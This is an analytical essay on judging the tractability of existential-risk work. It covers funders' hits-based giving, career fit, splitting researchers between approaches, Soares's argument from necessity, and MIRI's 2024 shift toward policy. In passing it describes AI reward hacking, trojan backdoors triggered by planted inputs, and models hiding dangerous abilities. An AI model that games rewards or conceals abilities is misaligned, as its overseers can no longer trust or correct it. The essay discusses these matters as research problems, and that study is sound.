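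The economist Lant Pritchett made a case for research on economic growth without needing to know what share of world poverty economists had solved. He supposed that all the world's economists cost about $6 billion a year, or $300 billion over 50 years, and that China's change of economic policy produced $14 trillion of extra output. If all their work raised the chance of that change by only 4 percentage points, it was worth $560 billion, or about $1.90 per dollar spent. A well-tested anti-poverty programme returned about $1.70.

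But he knew that China had changed its policy and roughly what the change was worth, so he only had to guess how much credit economists deserved. For existential risk, a direct estimate requires guessing how much a project reduces the risk in absolute terms, which is at least as hard as guessing what share of the problem it solves.

When a project has no track record, it can still help to calculate how much it would have to lower the chance of extinction to do as well as bed nets. At GiveWell's figure of about $4,100 per death averted, $10 million spent on bed nets would avert about 2,400 deaths. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, and we ignore future generations, a $10 million project would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 3.3 million to match that. At the same rate, $10 billion would have to lower it by 0.03 percentage points.

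Many people would think that a low bar for good work on AI or pandemics. Putting the question this way helps because they only have to judge whether a project clears the bar, and they don't need to value the distant future. But the bar is so low that no one could observe whether a project had cleared it. If one assessor thinks $10 million lowers the risk by one in a million and another thinks it lowers it by one in 100 million, the cost per life is $1,250 for the first and $125,000 for the second, and neither can hope to see a result that would show who is right. The estimates also need shrinking, and the estimate for a project that might raise the risk needs a negative term as well.

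### Betting on hits

*Hits-based giving* means accepting that most grants will fail in the hope that a few will succeed well enough to make up for the rest. Karnofsky justified the 2016 decision this way, writing that the funder was acting because it saw a risk worth taking, not because it was confident about what would happen. On this approach, a low chance of success doesn't rule out a grant if the success would be large enough.

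A funder using this approach still needs probabilities to tell a 5% chance from a 0.05% chance, but the approach changes how to interpret failure. If each of 20 grants has a 5% chance of being a hit, there is a 36% chance that none of them will be. A funder with no hits after 20 grants might have chosen well and been unlucky. If each grant had only a 1% chance, the probability of no hits would be 82%. That is little more than twice as high, so 20 failures are only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

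Over hundreds of grants, the record would become informative if the funder could recognise hits. A successful vaccine is easy to recognise because trials test whether it works. Suppose reviewers correctly identify 80% of hits and mistake only 1% of failures for hits. If 5% of grants are hits, about four in five of the successes they report will be real. For existential risk work, reviewers must rely on signs such as influential papers, respected organisations and techniques that companies adopt. If they mistake 10% of failures for hits instead of 1%, only about 30% of the successes they report will be real.

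RLHF, the training method that helped make ChatGPT popular, would look like a success by most of these signs. If Nielsen is right that it sped up a dangerous race, a funder who learned from this success would look for similar grants, which would also do harm.

Karnofsky hoped to enlarge the field, and he argued that building up fields is slow work that philanthropy does well. Treating a larger field as a hit makes hits easier to see, since people can count the researchers who enter, but it also makes them less meaningful. If more researchers count as success even when their research leads nowhere, hardly any outcome would count as failure. Karnofsky promised to review progress in about a year and reconsider how senior staff spent their time. A review like that can establish whether the funder found good people to support, but not whether the danger fell.

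A funder might recognise a hit when a project removes a specific, observable cause of danger. Someone who paid for the discovery of a large asteroid on a collision course would know within weeks that the project had succeeded. In AI, the nearest equivalent might be a method that reliably catches a dangerous behaviour that other tests missed in a system a company was about to release. The funder would still have to judge how much damage the behaviour would have done and whether someone else would have caught it.

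### Checking the judgements against events

Nobody can check a tractability number for AI risk by measuring what share of the risk has gone away. But these numbers depend on other beliefs, and people can check some of those against events.

Karnofsky's 2012 assessment relied heavily on the idea that advanced software would naturally take the form of tools. Developers have since built many agents, including the ones that did the research for Chen and colleagues. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to gain power over their rivals, but he thought programmers in such a hurry would ignore any safety theory. The spread of agents therefore weakens one of his reasons for thinking the Institute's work harmful, but it doesn't show that the work was useful.

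Another of his 2012 remarks has held up better. He noticed that programmers judged the intelligence of systems such as Siri by their helpfulness, and suggested that good behaviour might become part of building a capable system. RLHF is partly an example of this, though the failures that Chen and colleagues studied are evidence that helpfulness isn't enough to ensure good behaviour.

Karnofsky's 2016 judgement that researchers could work on relevant problems straight away also looks good so far, though relevance is necessary but not sufficient for tractability. He described systems that would exploit their reward instead of doing what their designers wanted, and a decade later Chen and colleagues list reward hacking among known failures. He had been most doubtful about this judgement because he used to expect technical work to be obsolete by the time it mattered.

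For slowing AI development, the judgement was about politics. In 2016 Karnofsky thought premature regulation was already "a live risk" and wanted to avoid making it more likely, because the AI systems of the time did a lot of good, posed few dangers, and might move abroad or underground if governments intervened. A funder who agreed would have given a campaign to slow AI down a negative score, however easy it was to win. Another funder with the same view of the campaign's political chances could have given it a high score if they thought delay would give researchers time to solve alignment.

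Political forecasts can be tested against events, such as whether a government passes a law or a company pauses its training runs. If one forecaster gave a law a 5% chance and another gave it 50%, its passage would favour the second by ten to one. A decade without a catastrophe provides weaker evidence for choosing between rival estimates of extinction risk. People who call a policy infeasible are often judging current opinion, which a serious accident can change quickly. Forecasts should therefore give a fair amount of weight to the possibility of such an accident.

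A correct forecast of this kind still doesn't give a funder the number in the formula, which measures what extra resources would change. Suppose a law had a 30% chance of passing without a campaign and a 35% chance with one. If the campaign runs and the law passes, the probability that the campaign made the difference is 5/35, or about 14%. If governments act mainly because an accident has frightened them, the campaign may deserve even less credit, or it may have mattered because it had a workable bill ready when they wanted one, and the vote wouldn't show which.

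## Choosing careers and dividing work across a field

Like funders, people choosing a career lack an estimate of tractability, but they have fewer ways to hedge. A funder can spread money over twenty grants, while one person can work on only one or two problems at a time. What a year of work achieves also depends on who does it, so career advisers add personal fit to the framework as a fourth factor.

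### Personal fit

*Personal fit* is how well a person is likely to do in a particular line of work. 80,000 Hours scores it from 0 to 4 and adds the result to the problem's other scores. Someone who could become a world leader in the field scores 4, a fairly motivated person with some relevant skills scores 2, and someone with no relevant skills or no motivation scores 0. The rubric's scale is logarithmic, so a score of 4 counts for 100 times as much as a score of 0, enough to cancel the 4-point gap that 80,000 Hours looks for before trusting a ranking. Fit matters less to people who earn money in order to donate it, because a dollar achieves the same whoever gives it.

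Definitions of fit differ in whom they compare a person with. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* uses the typical worker in the field. EA Forum's *Personal fit* uses the other people likely to take the job, which is closer to the difference the person would make by taking it. Suppose a researcher would produce three times as much as the typical person in the field, and the runner-up for the post would produce two and a half times as much as that typical person. By taking the job, the researcher adds only half a typical person's output, before counting what the runner-up does instead.

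In *The Three Axes of Success*, Meng-Chi Chen (2026) scores all four factors from 0 to 5 and multiplies the scores. The table gives three of Chen's examples, with the products worked out.

| Option | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Fit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate awareness campaigns | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Testing poor housing for lead | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 128 |
| Internship in AI interpretability | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 180 |

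The scores multiply, so a zero on any factor makes the product zero. For someone with no background in machine learning, the internship is worth almost nothing, however important AI safety is. This is an advantage over the 80,000 Hours rubric, where even a hopeless fit only divides the result by 100.

A drawback of the five-point scale is that it makes the survival of civilisation only two and a half times as important as lead in some people's homes, whereas the 80,000 Hours scale for importance covers a factor of 100 million. Small changes in tractability therefore decide the ranking. If the internship scored 2 for tractability instead of 3, its product would be 120 and lead testing would come first. Even relabelling every 3 as 2.5, which keeps the scores in the same order, would lower the product to 125 and put lead testing first. Chen asks only that people be able to rank their options,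 but the result of multiplying scores also depends on the size of the gaps between those scores.

Chen's definitions also count crowding twice. Chen defines tractability as the amount of the problem solved per unit of effort, then multiplies it by the inverse of the resources already in use. The original framework avoids this by measuring tractability per proportional increase in resources. With logarithmic returns, the next person's work in a field ten times as large is worth a tenth as much, but Chen's definitions would value it at a hundredth.

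### Mapped and unmapped careers

A career path is well mapped when people know how to enter it, get regular evidence of how they are doing, and can estimate their chance of success. In medicine, people enter through degrees and licences, track their progress through exams and promotions, and can look up how many students qualify. Academia is mapped well enough for 80,000 Hours to offer a rule of thumb. If about half the graduate students in a subject go into academia, a student in the top quarter can guess that they would rank in the top half of academics.

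Some existential risk work has an established career path because it belongs to an older profession. People who look for asteroids train as astronomers, and people who track epidemics train in public health. Many alignment researchers can follow the usual route into machine learning, at least until they have to choose a research question. Other roles have no standard way in. 80,000 Hours notes that many AI companies have hired people with no background in AI because they had done something impressive elsewhere, which is encouraging for outsiders but gives them no specific next step.

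Short training programmes fill part of this gap. In *Announcing* (2025), yams, peterbarnett and colleagues describe a research fellowship planned for early 2026 by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It was to last eight weeks, mostly online, with a stipend of $1,200 for a 40-hour week. A programme like this lets someone try the work for two months instead of committing to a degree. It can also supply a base rate for admission. If 500 people applied for 10 places, an average applicant would have a 2% chance of getting in. Nobody can look up the chance that someone who gets in will go on to reduce existential risk.

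Promotion has the same limitation, because an alignment researcher would have to earn it through proxies such as influential papers or good benchmark results. Someone can therefore be an excellent fit for a job that makes no difference to the risk. If the work increases the risk, a talented person will do more harm by getting more of it done.

Fit can nevertheless make a large difference to output. 80,000 Hours cites a study of leaders in several fields in which the top 10% made about half of all contributions and the bottom 50% made about 15%. On average, a member of the top tenth contributed about 17 times as much as a member of the bottom half. Some of this gap is luck, because two equally able researchers may choose equally promising questions and one question may turn out to be much easier. Luck probably explains more of the gap where nobody knows how hard the problems are.

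Fit is also hard to predict. In a review of a century of research on hiring, the best method, an interview with set questions and ratings, correlated only 0.42 with job performance. The correlation was 0.33 for short samples of the work, 0.19 for unstructured interviews, and 0.07 for years of experience. If both interview ratings and performance follow a normal distribution, a candidate rated above 84% of the others has about a one-in-three chance of being below average in the job.

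80,000 Hours recommends that people test a career in stages, starting with a few hours of reading, then talking to people in the field, then spending one to four weeks on a project, and only then considering an internship or degree. It also suggests applying for many jobs, since employers are usually better than applicants at predicting who will do well. This is also good advice for careers with no standard route. But the tests only show whether someone can do the work and would like it.

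People have to rely on judgement to decide whether the work matters, and career choice is a poor setting for training that judgement. 80,000 Hours says that intuition becomes unreliable when results take a long time to arrive, when people get little practice and when conditions keep changing. All three problems apply to ordinary careers, and even more to existential risk work.

### Whether the largest risk should decide

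Some effective altruists have argued on the EA Forum that AI is so much more dangerous than anything else that nearly everyone trying to reduce existential risk should work on it. They say this applies to most people with a background in biology too, because AI safety and governance need a very wide range of skills. Others reply that someone exceptionally well suited to preventing nuclear war could reduce the total risk more by doing that, since knowing how to align advanced AI would not help a civilisation that destroyed itself before building it.

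The disagreement is partly about two ratios, one between the sizes of the risks and one between the shares of each risk that a particular person could remove. Ord estimates that AI is roughly three times as dangerous as engineered pathogens. On that estimate, a virologist should stay in biology if the share of pathogen risk they could remove is more than three times the share of AI risk they could remove. If AI is 100 times as dangerous, the share has to be more than 100 times as large, and a factor of 100 is the whole range of the 80,000 Hours fit score.

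Kwa's hundredfold range describes differences between problems, not between people, so it doesn't settle this. A professor of virology with good political connections might easily have 100 times more effect on pandemic policy than on alignment, particularly if nobody would hire them to work on AI. A first-year student has no such advantage yet, so the size of the risks should count for more in their choice. 80,000 Hours also warns that people underestimate how knowledgeable and enthusiastic they could become about an unfamiliar problem.

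Uncertainty about the risks complicates the comparison. Suppose the virologist could remove ten times as large a share of pathogen risk as of AI risk, and thinks AI is equally likely to be 3 or 100 times as dangerous as pathogens. If they know the size of the pathogen risk but are unsure about AI, moving to AI is about five times better in expectation, because most of the value comes from the case where AI is 100 times as dangerous. If they know the size of the AI risk but are unsure about pathogens, staying is about 1.7 times better in expectation. The virologist therefore needs an estimate of each risk, not just the ratio between them.

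People choosing a career also have to avoid counting the size of the risk twice. If they directly estimate how much their career would lower the probability of extinction, that estimate already includes the size of the risk, so they shouldn't multiply the estimate by it.

### One more person and a whole field

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, recommend the three-factor framework to AI researchers but warn that one common mistake is using it to direct a whole community, because it estimates the value of adding one more person. If everyone left the problems that aren't neglected, those problems would soon become very neglected. They therefore consider the framework unsuitable for entire research communities, influential thinkers and grantmakers. Excluding grantmakers is awkward because the framework came from one. A small donor can reasonably treat the rest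 of the field as fixed, but a funder who pays for much of a field changes the neglectedness score by acting on it.

Suppose 100 researchers can work on either of two approaches, both with logarithmic returns, and doubling the number of people on the first achieves three times as much as doubling the number on the second. With *a* people on the first approach and *b* on the second, the total value is

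3 ln a + ln b

One more person adds about 3/*a* to the first approach or 1/*b* to the second. The best split makes these gains equal, so *a* must be three times *b*, with 75 people on the first approach and 25 on the second.

If each approach starts with ten people, a newcomer does three times as much good by joining the first. If 80 newcomers all act on this at once, the split becomes 90 to 10, and the next person would do three times as much good by joining the second. If the newcomers instead arrived one at a time and checked the current numbers, they would join the first approach until it had 30 people and then divide themselves between the two.

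| People on each approach | Value of one more on the first | Value of one more on the second | Number of well-divided researchers who would achieve as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 88 |
| 75 and 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 100 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 91 |
| 99 and 1 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 55 |

Sending 90 people to the better approach wastes the equivalent of nine researchers, and sending 99 wastes almost half the field.

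The other mistake Hendrycks and Mazeika describe is giving too much weight to neglectedness. It is often the easiest factor to estimate, so researchers dismiss a problem because others are already interested in it, without asking how important or tractable it is. In the example, people who always joined the smaller group would end up with a 50–50 split and waste the equivalent of 12 researchers. Neglectedness helps a newcomer see which approach is short of people, but the best final split depends only on how much each doubling achieves, which is importance multiplied by tractability.

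A field therefore has to estimate tractability, though it can tolerate moderate errors. If the true weights were 1.5 to 1, the best split would be 60–40, and a field that stuck to 75–25 would waste the equivalent of only about five researchers. If the first approach were a tenth as tractable as people thought, the same split would waste about 45. An individual can't spread the error in this way, because they join one approach or the other and may choose the wrong one.

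Coordination also changes who should do what. Suppose one researcher would produce 10 units of value in alignment or 8 in biosecurity, another would produce 6 or 2, and each field needs one of them. The total is 12 if the first researcher takes the alignment job and 14 if the second does, even though the first is better at alignment than the second and would produce more there than in biosecurity. According to the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours has added a person's comparative advantage within the effective altruism community to its career framework to account for this. To use comparative advantage, people need to know one another's abilities and trust that someone will fill the other job.

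### The argument from necessity

The example of the two approaches assumes that each does some good without the other. If survival depends on solving a particular problem, a field that chooses the tractable parts may do excellent work and still leave the necessary part undone. Nate Soares of MIRI made this case in July 2022, predicting "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem that was too hard.

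The part he considers necessary concerns a problem he calls the *sharp left turn*. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start working far outside the situations it was trained on, but the good behaviour it learned in training won't carry over. His analogy is evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced a species that invented birth control. In his previous post on the subject, *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that almost nobody was working on the technical challenges that seemed most central and unavoidable to him.

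Soares asks whether each of about a dozen research plans would solve this problem if it succeeded. He thinks dividing an AI system into narrow services is an attempt to avoid the problem. He wants much more interpretability research, but doubts that most of it is ambitious enough. He expects Wentworth's research on whether different minds form the same basic concepts to fail, but considers it a real attempt because success would solve a large part of the problem. He compares the field to one that responds to the threat of pandemics mainly by encouraging people to eat better.

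Most of the post is imagined conversations with other researchers, and Soares warns that he has probably misunderstood some of them. The post is therefore better evidence of how one experienced researcher divides up the problem than of what the field was doing. Researchers who don't expect a sharp left turn can also accept his description of their plans without agreeing that the plans leave out anything necessary.

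Suppose alignment has an easy part with a 90% chance of being solved and a hard part with a 1% chance, and survival requires both. The chance of survival is then 0.9%. A hundred more researchers could raise the first figure to 99% or the second to 2%. Judged separately, the easy part looks nine times more tractable. But work on the easy part would raise the chance of survival by only 0.09 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the hard part, which is ten times as much. A filter that scores each part by how much of it people can solve would therefore select the wrong one. The full formula avoids this error if the scorer measures progress by the chance of survival.

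However, working on a necessary problem isn't always effective. If the hundred researchers could raise the chance of solving the hard part only from 1% to 1.05%, they would do more good on the easy part, even though no amount of success there would be enough on its own. They could also work on something else, such as pandemics. The case for working on a necessary problem therefore still needs a tractability estimate. In this example, the researchers would have to raise the chance of solving the hard part by 0.1 percentage points to do as much good as they would on the easy part.

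Soares thinks the problem is "normally hard" and that hardly anyone has tried to solve it. He would expect some of the more relevant theoretical research to take a century at the previous decade's rate of progress, but he suggests that having fifty people work on it instead of three to six might change that. If the work divided perfectly, fifty people would finish in about a decade. He would also be more hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent research programmes. If each programme had a 1% chance of success and they were completely independent, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. If they all relied on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be close to zero.

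The argument also depends on how sure someone is that the hard part is necessary. If it isn't, the chance of survival in the example is the chance of solving the easy part, which a hundred more researchers can raise by nine percentage points. Someone would have to be about 92% sure that the hard part was necessary before sending those researchers to work on it. If the researchers could raise the chance of solving the hard part from 1% to 10%, the required confidence would fall to about 53%. People who are less certain than Soares therefore need to be more optimistic about what extra work on the hard part would achieve.

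Hendrycks and Mazeika reject the idea of a single decisive problem. They measure reliability in "nines", so a system that works 99% of the time has two and one that works 99.9% has three. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely, and people can keep adding them without ever reaching zero risk. They argue that the value of adding nines doesn't fall steeply where a failure would be permanent. This claim is about the value of each nine, but tractability also depends on the resources needed to add it.

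Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend studying small versions of future problems that researchers can measure now. One example is a trojan, a hidden behaviour planted in a neural network and triggered by a particular input. In one study, researchers reconstructed the triggers well enough to remove the behaviour, even though the reconstructions didn't look like the originals. Hendrycks and Mazeika think this might help with more capable systems that hide dangerous abilities, but acknowledge that it may be irrelevant if those abilities look very different from planted ones.

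They are much less hopeful about designing a completely safe system through theory alone. Without experiments, they argue, researchers can't discard bad ideas quickly and will probably miss variables that people usually discover by accident. They still think abstract work can help clarify goals and identify possible failures. They judge a problem's tractability by whether it has benchmarks and researchers are making progress on them. This is a sensible test for a student who needs results within a few years, but if everyone in the field applied it, nobody would work on a problem that had no benchmark yet. This objection is close to Wentworth's complaint about visible results.

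### MIRI's change of strategy

Technical research was MIRI's main focus from 2000 until about 2022, according to MIRI (2025). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy change were now the organisation's top priority, even though MIRI had as much reason as anyone to stay with the hard part of alignment because it was necessary. MIRI had become more pessimistic that people would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt the most advanced AI development for long enough to find a realistic way forward.

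MIRI was reasoning from tractability. Its view of where its effort could help had changed, but nothing in the announcement suggests that alignment had become less necessary. On Soares's account, very few people were working on the central problem, so MIRI's move away from it would leave it even more neglected. The move makes sense only if MIRI expected its staff to achieve more elsewhere.

MIRI's estimate of political tractability had also changed quickly. In his 2022 post, Soares wrote that the opportunity for AI companies to agree not to race had passed in about 2015. He thought global coordination couldn't be done, though he encouraged people to prove him wrong, and he thought the world would need technical solutions in any case. Less than two years later, MIRI had made an international agreement its main hope. Its new view may well be better informed, but an estimate that can change this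 much in two years is a weak basis for choosing a forty-year career.

The reasons in the newsletter concern how likely alignment and an agreement are to succeed, whereas the formula measures how much extra work would change each likelihood. Suppose alignment has a 2% chance of success and an agreement has a 10% chance. If MIRI's staff could raise the first by 0.5 percentage points and the second by 0.1, they should stay with alignment, assuming that either success would be equally valuable. A low chance of success is a reason to leave a project only if it also means that more work would make little difference.

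In a 2024 reply to Roko's forum post, a member of MIRI's communications team said that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". During its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI defended trying unusual things that each had a small chance of working, without exhaustively justifying every one. This approach is much like hits-based giving. The fundraiser raised just over $1.8 million, plus matching funds, towards a target of $6 million.

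The change also raised the question of personal fit. A reader of MIRI's strategy update pointed out that MIRI might have recruited its staff for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, while policy and outreach may need different skills. On the 80,000 Hours scale, a mathematician whose fit score fell from 4 to 2 would become a tenth as effective. That person would do more good by moving only if policy were more than ten times as promising, although MIRI could also hire other people to do the new work.
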